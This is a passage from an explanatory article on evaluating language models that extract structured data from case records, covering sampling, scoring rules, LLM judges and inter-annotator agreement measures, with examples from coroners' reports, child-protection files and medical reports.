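Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of values per record and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same record. Dividing the total number of values by the design effect gives the number of independent values that would be equally informative. With about 40 values per patient and an assumed correlation of 0.1, the 395 values are as informative as about 81 independent ones, and the interval widens to 74–90%.

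Checking a few fields in many records is therefore better than checking many fields in a few. With the same correlation, 40 fields in each of 10 records give as much information as about 82 independent cells, while 5 fields in each of 80 records give as much as about 286. The second design takes more annotator time if annotators spend most of their time reading the record. Researchers who don't know the correlation can estimate the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from their data and seeing how much the result varies. They have to draw whole records, because drawing individual cells would treat the cells as independent.

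### Finding rare cases in coroners' reports

Random samples work poorly for rare conditions. Coroners in England and Wales write a "prevention of future deaths" report when an inquest reveals a danger that could cause more deaths. *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports* (Osian, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to search 4,730 of these reports, published between July 2013 and November 2023, for suicides of people aged 18 or under. GPT-4.1 flagged 73 reports, of which a random sample of 146 would have contained only about two.

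A review by the Office for National Statistics had found 37 cases, but it covered a shorter period, starting in January 2015. The model flagged 62 reports in that period. The office's researchers had searched for candidates by the categories on the judiciary's website, and around 70% of reports have no category, so they could easily have missed some cases. The office hasn't released its list of reports, so Osian and colleagues couldn't check whether the model had found all 37.

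To test the model, the researchers sampled flagged and unflagged reports separately (stratified sampling), taking all 73 flagged reports and a random 73 of the 4,657 unflagged ones. Three psychiatrists, all co-authors of the paper, read the 146 reports independently, without knowing which ones the model had flagged or that half of the sample was flagged. They disagreed on 27 reports and settled those in a meeting. One difficulty was age, which coroners don't have to record, so the psychiatrists sometimes had to judge what was most probable.

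The final labels matched the model's answers in 97% of the sample, where half of the reports were flagged, compared with only 1.5% in the archive. The published kappa of 0.93 implies five mismatches, but Osian and colleagues don't report how many were false alarms and how many were missed cases. The difference matters a great deal because the psychiatrists checked all 73 flagged reports but only about one in 64 of the unflagged ones. Each false alarm is therefore a single error, whereas one missed case in the sample would suggest that the model had missed about 64 in the archive.

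Even if the psychiatrists found no missed cases in a random sample of 73 unflagged reports, the model could have missed many. If a share *p* of the unflagged reports are missed cases, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − *p*)⁷³. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4%, so 4% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Four percent of the 4,657 unflagged reports is about 190, more than twice as many as the model flagged. With 190 missed cases, its recall would be below 30%.

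The true number is probably much lower, since a model that finds around 70 cases is unlikely to miss 190 similar ones. Showing this with a random sample would require reading many reports. Even if the psychiatrists had checked 300 unflagged reports and found no missed cases, the upper limit would still be 1% of the unflagged reports, or about 47.

In a more efficient design, researchers would read every unflagged report that the website categorises as a child death or a suicide, or that mentions a school or a children's mental health service, and then read a random sample of the rest. Most missed cases would probably be in the first group. Neither design would find a child whose age can't be inferred from the report.

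The psychiatrists judged only whether each report concerned a child's suicide. GPT-4.1 also recorded who received each report and which of 23 kinds of concern the coroner raised, but those fields have no reference labels.

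## Scoring extracted fields against the reference

A program can compare the model's table with the reference labels, but the score depends on the rules for what counts as a match. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with a human coder on 72.1% of values under an exact-match rule and on 75.8% under a looser one. The rules for blank fields and lists can make a much larger difference.

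### Checking the form and normalising values

The scoring program first checks that the model's answer is valid JSON and fits the schema. An answer that fails can either score zero or be left out. In Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, the models got 72.9% of fields right in their valid answers, but only 4.6% when invalid answers counted as zero. The higher figure leaves out the hardest documents, for which no model gave a valid answer, so it doesn't show how well the models would do if only their formatting were fixed.

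The next step is normalisation, which puts values in a standard form so that "3 March 2025" matches "2025-03-03". For the endometriosis reports, Li and colleagues standardised dates and numbers and ignored differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. Zhang and colleagues recognised eight date formats but normalised little else, so the text "1,000" would not match the number 1000. Normalisation can also introduce errors. A program that assumes American dates will read 3/4/2025 as 4 March, even if it comes from a British file and means 3 April.

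The program also needs a rule for fields the model omits. Unlike Contextual AI, Zhang and colleagues score an omitted field the same way as an explicit null. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) penalises both for the missing value, and penalises an omitted field again for the missing name.

### Pairing up the items in a list

For lists, the program has to match the model's entries to the reference entries before comparing them. For example, a child-protection file may mention three earlier reports, and the model may leave out the first.

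| Position | Reference | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 May 2019, unsubstantiated | 17 November 2021, substantiated |
| 2 | 17 November 2021, substantiated | 30 August 2023, unsubstantiated |
| 3 | 30 August 2023, unsubstantiated | (nothing) |

If the program compares entries by position, it counts none of the six values as correct, even though the model recovered four of them and its only error was the omission.

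Many benchmarks avoid this problem with the Hungarian algorithm. The program counts the mismatched values between each reference entry and each model entry, and the algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total. Here it pairs the two reports from 2021 and the two from 2023, with no mismatches, and leaves the 2019 report unpaired. The algorithm doesn't need to try every pairing, which matters because two lists of 20 entries allow about 2.4 quintillion. Zhang and colleagues use this method, as does *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark of forms.

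Choosing the best fit can inflate the score. If the model had also invented an unsubstantiated report from 2020, the algorithm would pair it with the missed report from 2019 and count their shared outcome as a correct value. According to *Object Aligner* (2026), which presents a scoring tool, Amazon's Stickler library deals with this by treating pairs that have too little in common as false detections.

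Contextual AI instead uses a language model to pair the entries. The model can match entries that describe the same event in different words, but it can also make mistakes.

Ignoring order is wrong for some lists, such as the steps of a treatment. Object Aligner therefore lets developers specify for each list whether order matters.

### Choosing a rule for each field

Different fields need different standards of correctness. An identification number is either right or wrong, but a rounded amount may be close enough, and "maternal grandmother" means the same as "the mother's mother". Contextual AI's schemas therefore include a scoring rule for every field, such as an exact match, a numerical tolerance (0.1% for amounts), a comparison of spelling, or a judgement by a language model.

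An unsuitable scoring rule can hide serious errors. Spelling comparisons often use the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. The dates 2025-03-03 and 2025-03-08 differ in one of ten characters, so they are 90% similar. Contextual AI accepts fields scored with this rule if they are at least 80% similar. That threshold is sensible for misspelt names but would be a bad choice for dates, because it would accept this error.

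### Correct, wrong, missing and spurious answers

After comparing the fields, the program sorts the results into categories. The usual categories come from the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations in which research groups tested their extraction programs on the same texts. *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics*, by Chinchor and Sundheim, describes the scoring for the 1993 conference. The table applies the MUC-5 categories to the faulty row from the family example.

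| Reference | Model | Category | Type of error | Fields in the faulty row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Same value | Correct | None | 3 |
| Value | Different value | Incorrect | Misreading | 1 |
| Value | Null | Missing | Omission | 1 |
| Null | Value | Spurious | Invented value | 2 |
| Null | Null | Noncommittal | None | 1 |

The 1993 scoring also gave half a point for partly correct answers. By 1998, according to *MUC-7 Test Scores*, the organisers gave no partial credit.

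In the Sydney study of injecting drug use, precision and recall covered only the "yes" answers to one question at a time. For a whole row, the formulas are:

precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + spurious)

recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + missing)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A misreading lowers both precision and recall, because the model gave a wrong value and also failed to give the right one. An invented value lowers only precision, and an omission lowers only recall.

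*From archive to resource* (2026), which covers extraction from study reports, instead treats a wrong value as a false positive but not a false negative. With the usual formula, recall then ignores misreadings, so the faulty row would have a recall of 3/4 rather than 3/5. The study also counts partly correct values as fully correct.

### Three scores for the same row

The faulty row can look mediocre or quite good, depending on how the program scores nulls.

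| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A correct null counts as a right answer | 4 of 8 fields | 50% |
| Only filled values count | precision 3/6, recall 3/5 | F1 of 0.55 |
| "No", 0 and null count as the same answer | 7 of 8 fields | 88% |

Under the last rule, the invented values and the omission count as correct, so the only remaining error is the misreading about the father's drinking. The rule makes sense for some fields. Zhang and colleagues, for example, accept either "false" or null for certain blank checkboxes on scanned forms, and they specify those fields before scoring. For domestic violence, though, the rule would treat a family in which a caseworker ruled out violence the same as one in which nobody asked.

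Crediting correct nulls can reward a model for extracting nothing. If a schema has 100 fields and a typical record states only 10 of them, a model that always returns null is right on 90% of the fields. This is why Chinchor and Sundheim left correct blanks out of their measures. Many early programs filled in very little, and crediting their blanks would have changed the rankings of all 17 systems in one of the 1992 tests.

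Leaving out correct nulls has a drawback too, because F1 then doesn't show how often the model filled a field that should have been blank. In the faulty row, the model invented a value for two of the three fields the record doesn't cover. A study should therefore state its rule for nulls and report the number of answers in each of the five categories, so readers can calculate whichever score they need.

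### Averaging over records and fields

A score for a whole test set also depends on how the researchers average the results. Suppose an agency tests a model on ten files. The model gets 45 of the 90 values right in one long file, and all 10 values right in each of the other nine.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-average: pool all the values | 135 of 180 | 75% |
| Macro-average: score each file, then take the mean | (50% + 9 × 100%) / 10 | 95% |
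| Whole-record score: count files with no errors | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The micro-average is the best guide to the number of errors in the finished table, but a few long files can dominate it. The macro-average gives every file the same weight. Researchers can also macro-average over fields, so that rarely filled fields count as much as common ones. The whole-record score is useful when a single error makes a row unusable.

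Some studies mix these methods. Zhang and colleagues pool the values within each document and then average over documents. The 4.6% from Contextual AI's benchmark is a micro-average. Company filings, which all scored zero, account for 84% of the benchmark's fields. Without the filings the score is 28.0%, and weighting the five document types equally gives 21.6%.

### The Structured Output Benchmark

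*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models. Each task consisted of a question, a schema and a text to extract the answer from. The texts were Wikipedia passages, PDF pages (some old scans) and meeting transcripts. The models received the pages and meetings as text, so the test doesn't measure how well they read images or understand speech.

| Source | Tasks | Best model | Values exactly right | Answers that fit the schema |
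|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | 5,000 | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% |
| PDF pages | 209 | Gemma 4 31B | 67.2% | 99.5% |
| Meeting transcripts | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% |

On the Wikipedia passages, the median model's answers fit the schema 97.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 reached 99.97%, but only 82.5% of its values were exactly right, and 48.6% of its answers were right in every field. Schema compliance was lower on the other sources, from 75% to 99.5% on PDF pages and from 54% to 99% on meetings.

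An answer that didn't fit the schema scored zero on every value, which affected the ranking on PDF pages. GLM-4.7 got 57.5% of values right there, almost ten points behind Gemma, but only 84.9% of its answers fit the schema. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 68%, the same as for Gemma. Gemma's lead therefore seems to come from following the schema, not from reading the pages better. The same calculation raises Gemini's score on meetings only to about 28%, so invalid answers don't explain the poor results there.

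List order probably explains some of the errors. The benchmark compares list items by position, so it marks correct tasks from a meeting as wrong if the model returns them in a different order. Singh and colleagues chose this rule because order matters in a timeline or a receipt, but they acknowledge that it also penalises reordering in lists where order doesn't matter. Nearly all the meeting schemas were in the most complex category, which includes lists of objects.

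Exact matching can also mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. The reference for one meeting gives the deadline as "December 1st", and a model's "First of December" counted as wrong. One schema requires a free-text explanation of the model's reasoning, which two people would hardly ever word identically. On a measure that gives partial credit for shared words, Gemini scored 46.4% on meetings, nearly twice its exact-match score.

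The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the models might do better in normal use. The test also predates the newest models. The researchers' email addresses are at interfaze.ai, so they appear to have a stake in one of the systems, Interfaze-Beta, which ranked sixth overall. The results are good evidence that valid JSON often contains wrong values, but the 23.7% doesn't mean the best model misunderstood three quarters of what people said in the meetings.

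### Exact or semantic matching

Exact matching takes little compute and always gives the same result, but it rejects some correct answers. A common compromise is to give partial credit for shared words, which can produce odd scores. Applying the Structured Output Benchmark's shared-word formula to some of the benchmark's own examples gives these results.

| Reference | Model | Same meaning? | Credit |
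|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | No | 0.57 |
| December 1st | First of December | Yes | 0.40 |
| American | United States | Yes, for a nationality | 0 |

The only wrong answer gets the most credit, because it shares "to" and "35" with the reference. Partial credit for shared words is therefore a poor way to score short factual values, where a single digit can change the meaning.

People can judge the meaning directly, as the human reviewers of French clinical notes did in *Leveraging Generative Large Language Models for Temporal Relation Extraction*. The reported rise in precision from 0.53 to 0.85 compares two different prompts. When each prompt is compared with itself, precision rose by 9 to 24 percentage points, with the largest increase from 0.61 to 0.85.

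Part of this increase came from gaps in the reference rather than differences in wording. For example, one note gave the number of seizures a patient had in 2015 and 2018, but the annotators hadn't linked those years to the seizures. A looser comparison with the same reference wouldn't have counted such dates as correct. The review covered only the answers the model gave, so it can't show how many dates the model missed.

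For most case-record fields, a better schema can reduce the need for semantic matching. If the field for the person who made the report has a fixed list of values, such as "parent", "other relative" and "teacher", the program can compare codes exactly, which makes the scoring unambiguous. However, the model then has to choose the right category, which can introduce new errors.

### Language models as judges

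Having people review every mismatch is expensive, so many projects use a language model to judge whether two values mean the same thing. The French study used gpt-oss-20b as the judge and gave it the note, the model's dates and the reference dates. Its judgments closely matched a human annotator's on a subset of the answers, but it made mistakes, such as sometimes accepting "that day" as the date of the report when the phrase referred to an earlier visit.

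Model judges are often too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's legal answers with human raters' verdicts. The judge rejected answers that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, but accepted answers that people rejected in only 0.9%, so GPT-4o scored 62.1% with the judge and 72.0% with the human raters. They typically disagreed over answers that were factually consistent but less specific than the reference.

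A judge can also repeat errors in the reference. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), five models graded a correct answer to a physics problem against a false solution, and all five marked the answer wrong because it didn't match. The same could happen with a case record if the reference contains a mistake and the judge doesn't check the record. Even a correct solution seemed to make the judges reject some valid answers that were worded differently.

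A judge may also favour answers from related models. Contextual AI used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge six models, two of them newer Gemini models. There is no evidence that this affected the results, but a judge from a different company would have removed the doubt.

These risks are smaller when the judge handles only a few of the fields. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested bibliographic entries. A program settled 94.1% of fields by exact or normalised matching, and a model judged the rest. A person reviewed 521 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 80.4% (kappa 0.67). That error rate would be worrying if the judge had scored every field, but replacing its labels in the sample with the human ones changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Leaving out the judged fields didn't change the ranking of the tested models.

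A project can apply exact rules first and use an LLM judge only for what remains. A person should then check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some that it accepted. The project should keep the judge and its prompt fixed while comparing extraction models, because a change in the score could otherwise come from the judge.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

F1 gives an omission the same weight as an invented value, but their consequences can differ greatly. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) argues that in clinical tools, the harm from missing or unsupported information depends on the task.

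Suppose an agency wants to find homes with firearms so caseworkers can talk to parents about safe storage. Fifty of its files mention a firearm in the home. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of a caseworker's time, and the agency decides missing a firearm is 20 times as bad.

| | Firearms missed | False alarms | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 60 | 0.61 | 2 × 20 + 60 = 100 |
| Model B | 8 | 10 | 0.82 | 8 × 20 + 10 = 170 |

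Model A is the better choice for this agency, even though Model B has a much higher F1. A researcher estimating how common firearms are might prefer Model B, because its total of 52 is much closer to the true 50 than Model A's 108.

The Message Understanding Conferences offered a general way to weight precision and recall:

F = (*β*² + 1) × precision × recall / (*β*² × precision + recall)

With *β* = 1 this is F1, and with *β* = 2 recall counts more than precision. The formula is convenient, but a penalty per error is easier to explain to the people the errors affect.

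Other benchmarks assign weights directly. *LitXBench* (2026), which covers experiments in scientific papers, bases half of the total score on measurements. To compare prompts, Tenckhoff and colleagues gave 10 points for a flawless answer and deducted 1 point for each deviating value or extra field, 2 for each missing value or field, and 15 if the model failed to return a usable answer. They deducted more for missing values because, they reasoned, somebody has to fill them in later. But in the same paper, they argue that a wrong value can be worse than a missing field because it can corrupt later steps unnoticed.

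For case records, the second argument is often stronger, since a null at least shows that information is missing. The weights should still depend on the field. A wrong report date may matter little to an agency that only counts cases per year, but could be serious if a legal deadline runs from that date. Because weights involve judgement, the agency should set them before it sees the models' scores and also publish the unweighted error counts.

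## Measuring agreement between annotators

Researchers measure agreement between annotators to check whether a codebook is clear enough for different people to apply consistently. They also use agreement to judge models on fields such as parental cooperation, where the best available answer is a trained reader's opinion.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of records on which two annotators gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but annotators can score well without reading the records. If 5% of an agency's files mention a firearm, two people who enter "no" every time will agree on every file.

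Chance-corrected coefficients take account of the agreement that the annotators' label frequencies alone would produce. The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the best-known one, kappa, in 1960:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the percent agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. To find *p*ₑ, one multiplies the shares of items that the two annotators put in each category and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

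Suppose two annotators read 1,000 files and record whether each mentions a firearm. Both enter "yes" for 30 files and "no" for 930, so they agree on 96% of files. In the other 40, each annotator enters "yes" for 20 files that the other marks "no". Each therefore enters "yes" for 50 files, or 5%. If they assigned their answers at random at these rates, both would enter "yes" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of files and "no" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%, so *p*ₑ is 90.5%. Kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.58, which means the annotators achieved 5.5 of the 9.5 percentage points of agreement possible beyond chance.

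### More annotators, missing labels and ordered categories

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. In 1971 the statistician Joseph Fleiss published a version for larger groups, which starts with the share of annotator pairs that agree on each record. If two of three annotators say "yes", one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the record scores 1/3. In general, if *n* annotators label a record and *n*ⱼ of them choose category *j*, the record's score is

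Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

The mean of these scores is *p*ₒ, and *p*ₑ is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all the labels. Different people can label different records, which suits a project with a pool of students, but every record needs the same number of labels.

In practice some labels are usually missing, a problem that *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a textbook chapter, describes as important and often overlooked. Krippendorff's alpha can handle it. The formula is

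α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between labels for the same record, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. If one of three annotators skipped a record, the other two still form a pair, so only records with a single label drop out. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), alpha works with any number of annotators, any type of scale and samples of any size.

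Alpha also works for ordered categories, because researchers can define disagreement as a distance. If a field rates harm from 1 to 4, entering 2 instead of 3 is a smaller mistake than entering 1 instead of 4. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) had already introduced partial credit for near misses between two annotators. The common quadratic version squares the gap, so a three-level gap counts nine times as much as a one-level gap. These weights treat the levels as evenly spaced, which is questionable if level 3 is an injury and level 4 is a death.

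Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced a coefficient called AC1. It has the same formula as kappa but a different *p*ₑ. If there are *q* categories and πₖ is the average share of labels in category *k*, then

*p*ₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (*q* − 1).

The idea is that annotators guess only on hard records, and that very uneven labels suggest that few records were hard. For a yes-or-no field, the agreement expected by chance is therefore 50% when half of the labels are "yes" and approaches zero as one answer becomes dominant, whereas in Cohen's kappa it approaches 100%.

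| Measure | Annotators | Records with missing labels | Ordered categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Usable with at least two labels | Every disagreement counts the same |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Drop out | Weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, same number per record | Not allowed in the original version | Every disagreement counts the same |
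| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Usable with at least two labels | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Extended version | Weighted version, AC2 |

### How prevalence changes kappa

Now suppose the same annotators read another 1,000 files and record whether each mentions alcohol, which is much more common. They again disagree on 40 files.

| | Firearms | Alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 30 | 480 |
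| Both say "no" | 930 | 480 |
| Only the first says "yes" | 20 | 20 |
| Only the second says "yes" | 20 | 20 |
| Percent agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha give the same results as Cohen's kappa here, to two decimal places.

The annotators made the same number of conflicting decisions in both sets, but kappa is far lower for firearms. When both annotators say "yes" equally often, the formula simplifies to

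κ = 1 − *d* / (2*p*(1 − *p*))

where *d* is the share of records on which they disagree and *p* is the share for which each says "yes". The denominator is 0.5 for alcohol but only 0.095 for firearms, so each disagreement lowers kappa about five times as much. To reach 0.92 on firearms, the annotators would have to disagree on fewer than eight of the 1,000 files.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar effect. Llama 3.1 8B classified about 6,000 notes from 100 cases at a Canadian child welfare agency by whether each note showed work towards a goal in the family's service plan. A researcher labelled the same notes and consulted colleagues at the agency on unclear ones. For the shortest cases, agreement was 80% and kappa was 0.60. Agreement was 73% both for cases of 233 to 387 days and for longer ones, but kappa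 was 0.40 in the first group and 0.47 in the second.

The published error rates imply that the researcher marked about 61% of notes as relevant in the group with a kappa of 0.40 and about 45% in the group with 0.47. This difference, together with the model's tendency to assign too many "yes" labels, accounts for the gap in kappa. Percent agreement also fell from short cases to long ones, so the model did do worse on long cases, but the rise in kappa from 0.40 to 0.47 doesn't mean that it made fewer mistakes on the longest ones.

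Kappas from samples with different prevalence therefore aren't directly comparable. This is a problem for studies that select equal numbers of positive and negative records (or flagged and unflagged ones, as in the coroners' study) and then apply the model to an archive where the condition is rare.

### Which coefficient to trust

Gwet developed AC1 because kappa can be very low even when annotators agree on nearly everything. For instance, if two annotators both say "no" for 980 of 1,000 files and each says "yes" for a different 10, they agree on 98% of files, but their kappa is −0.01 and their AC1 is 0.98. Xie (2013) argues that AC1 is the better choice for unordered categories.

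However, kappa's value isn't absurd, because these annotators never agreed on a "yes", which should worry anyone who needs to find the files with firearms. AC1 can also be far too high. If two people ignore the files and each say "yes" to a random 5%, they will agree on about 90.5% of them. Kappa is then 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.90.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as chance. When two careful annotators correctly enter "no" for 930 files, kappa's *p*ₑ implies that they could have matched on most of them by luck, while AC1 treats nearly all of those matches as deliberate. The label counts can't show which is right, because careful annotators and those who enter "no" out of habit can produce similar tables.

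Another option, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), sets chance agreement at 50% for every yes-or-no field. It equals 2*p*ₒ − 1, which is 0.92 for both firearms and alcohol. PABAK is therefore easy to compare across fields, but it contains no more information than percent agreement.

For a rare condition, the four counts are the most useful thing a study can publish, because readers can calculate any of these coefficients from them. If a study reports only AC1 or percent agreement, readers can't tell whether the annotators found the same cases. Kappa and F1 are better for that. Researchers should also choose the coefficient before they see the results, since in the firearms example the choice changes the figure from 0.58 to 0.96.

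### F1 between annotators

F1 can measure agreement between two annotators if one of them temporarily serves as the reference. It doesn't matter which, because swapping them swaps precision and recall and leaves F1 unchanged. If *a* is the number of items both annotators marked, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one of them marked, then

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*).

For firearms, this is 60 / 100 = 0.60. The 930 files on which both said "no" don't appear in the formula.

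Leaving out the joint "no" answers is an advantage when nobody can count them. Suppose two annotators highlight every drug name in a 300-word discharge letter. They implicitly agree that everything else isn't a drug name, but "everything else" could mean the remaining words, phrases or runs of consecutive words (the letter has 45,150 such runs in total). Kappa would depend on which of these was counted, and the choice is arbitrary.

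As the number of joint "no" answers grows, kappa approaches F1. With 30 joint "yes" answers and 20 disagreements each way, F1 is 0.60, while kappa is 0.579 with 930 joint "no" answers and 0.598 with 9,930. F1 is therefore close to the kappa one would get by counting a very large number of spans that neither annotator marked.

### Cut-offs for good agreement

Many studies describe their kappas with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate, those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial, and those above 0.80 are almost perfect. Krippendorff's usual standard for alpha is stricter. It requires more than 0.80 for firm conclusions and allows only tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.80, a range that Landis and Koch label substantial.

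These cut-offs are conventions. No calculation justifies 0.80 as a threshold, and Landis and Koch called their own divisions arbitrary. A fixed cut-off also does not adjust for prevalence. On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement is moderate for firearms but almost perfect for alcohol, although the annotators disagreed on 40 files for each.

Whether a kappa value is acceptable depends on how the disagreements would affect the intended use of the data. A researcher comparing broad trends over ten years might accept a kappa of 0.60 for a field if the errors stay similar from year to year, but an agency shouldn't accept it when using the same field to decide which families to visit.

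### Human agreement as a yardstick

Anyone can check some fields, such as the date of a report. Others, such as whether a parent cooperated, need judgement, and two trained people will sometimes read the same file differently. If experts match each other on only 80% of records, a model that matches them on 80% may be about as good as an expert. Researchers therefore compare the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

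Studies often compare a model's agreement with a consensus to the agreement between two individual people, which favors the model. Suppose two people and a model are each right in 90% of records on a yes-or-no field, with independent errors. The two people will agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of records. If they then discuss their disagreements and arrive at a correct consensus, the model will match it in 90% of records, so it looks eight points better than the people although it is equally accurate. Comparing the model with each person separately avoids this problem. Formal tests of whether a model can replace an annotator build on the same idea.

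### Parental cooperation in Zurich

Stoll, Perron and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks*, tested whether models could tell from child-protection reports if a mother or father had failed to cooperate with caseworkers. This is difficult because a parent may resist at first and cooperate later, or may only appear to comply. Two experts with social-work training independently judged both parents in 100 reports from the canton of Zurich, then reached a consensus. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched the consensus in 89% of the 200 judgements.

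| Pair (Cohen's kappa) | Mothers | Fathers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second expert | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Model and first expert | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Model and second expert | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Model and consensus | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| First expert and consensus | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Second expert and consensus | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

For fathers, the model agreed less with each expert (0.59 and 0.54) than the experts agreed with each other (0.65). For mothers, it agreed with each expert at least as well as they agreed with each other. Stoll and colleagues note that for fathers the model's agreement with the consensus (0.66) was close to the agreement between the experts, but this compares agreement with a consensus to agreement between individuals. The experts' kappas with the consensus aren't a fair benchmark for the model either, because the experts helped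 write the consensus.

With 100 reports, each kappa for fathers could plausibly be about 0.16 higher or lower, so the study can't show whether the model is worse than an expert at judging fathers. The evidence is clearer that fathers are harder to judge than mothers, for both the model and human annotators. The researchers think this is because caseworkers tend to contact mothers earlier and more often, and write about them in more detail in the reports.

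### Risk factors and substances in child-protection files

The benchmarks that Qi and colleagues built from Michigan investigation summaries also use kappa, but a program produced some of the labels. Each benchmark has 500 summaries, half with the risk factor and half without. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, when it reasoned step by step before answering.

| Risk factor | Where the labels came from | Quality of the labels | Model's kappa |
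|---|---|---|---|
| Substance problems | Trained social-work students | Kappa of 0.80 between students | 0.93 |
| Domestic violence | Trained social-work students | Kappa of 0.84 between students | 0.74 |
| Firearms | Word-matching rules | 4% false positives | 0.89 |
| Opioids | Word-matching rules | 3% errors | 0.96 |

For firearms and opioids, the model's output was compared with a word list, not with a human annotator's labels. A kappa of 0.96 shows that the model can closely reproduce the list's results, which is useful, but it doesn't show how well the model recognises opioid use that a caseworker described in other words.

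The students' kappas are for human judgement, but they can't be fairly compared with the model's. Qi and colleagues point out that the earlier studies measured them on records with natural prevalence, whereas the benchmarks are balanced. The published rates for domestic violence show how much prevalence can matter. The model found 93% of the summaries with domestic violence and correctly answered "no" for 93% of the others. If only 5% of summaries mentioned domestic violence, a model with the same two rates would have a kappa of 0.54.

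On a balanced sample, those rates should give a kappa of 0.93 + 0.93 − 1 = 0.86, not the published 0.74. Other rows have similar mismatches, which the researchers don't explain. Both sets of figures show the same general pattern, with domestic violence the hardest of the four for this model.

In a follow-up, *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026), Perron, Stoll and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b which substances a file mentioned. A reviewer checked 900 cases: 100 that the model had flagged for each of seven types of substance, 100 in which it had found no substance problem, and 100 in which it had found a problem but named no substance.

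| Substance | Flagged cases that were right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 100% | 1.00 |
| Opioids | 100% | 1.00 |
| Cannabis | 99% | 0.99 |
| Stimulants | 99% | 0.99 |
| Sedatives | 92% | 0.94 |
| Hallucinogens | 56% | 0.63 |
| Inhalants | 35% | 0.42 |

The low scores come from words with several meanings. In one file, the model classed tubes "for inhaling or snorting drugs" as evidence of inhalants, though the drugs were cocaine and heroin. Another file mentioned acid used to prepare crack cocaine, which the model took to mean LSD. Inhalants and LSD are also rare, so there are few true cases to outweigh such errors.

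The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem. All seven kappas fit a calculation that combines the 100 flagged cases for a substance with the 200 cases in which the model named no substance, and counts the model as right on all 200. Those 200 cases don't test a likely kind of omission, in which the model names one substance in a file but misses another, such as recording heroin but not the mother's drinking. The kappas therefore mostly measure precision. A single reviewer judged the model's answers and the passages it had quoted, so anchoring may also have raised agreement. Perron and colleagues argue that a model should be judged against the disagreement between qualified people, but the study couldn't measure that disagreement with only one reviewer.

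### Six kinds of medical report

Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on a larger scale in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*. They tested 15 open-weight models with six prompting methods on pathology and radiology reports in Dutch, English and Czech. The reports covered six medical topics, four of which had labels from more than one person.

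| Topic | Reports | Best model | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tumours | 289 | 0.95 | Not measured |
| Bowel cancer spread to the liver | 864 | 0.89 | Not measured |
| Neurodegenerative disease | 948 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Melanoma | 1,252 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Sarcoma | 80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Soft-tissue tumours, English | 300 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Soft-tissue tumours, Dutch | 327 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

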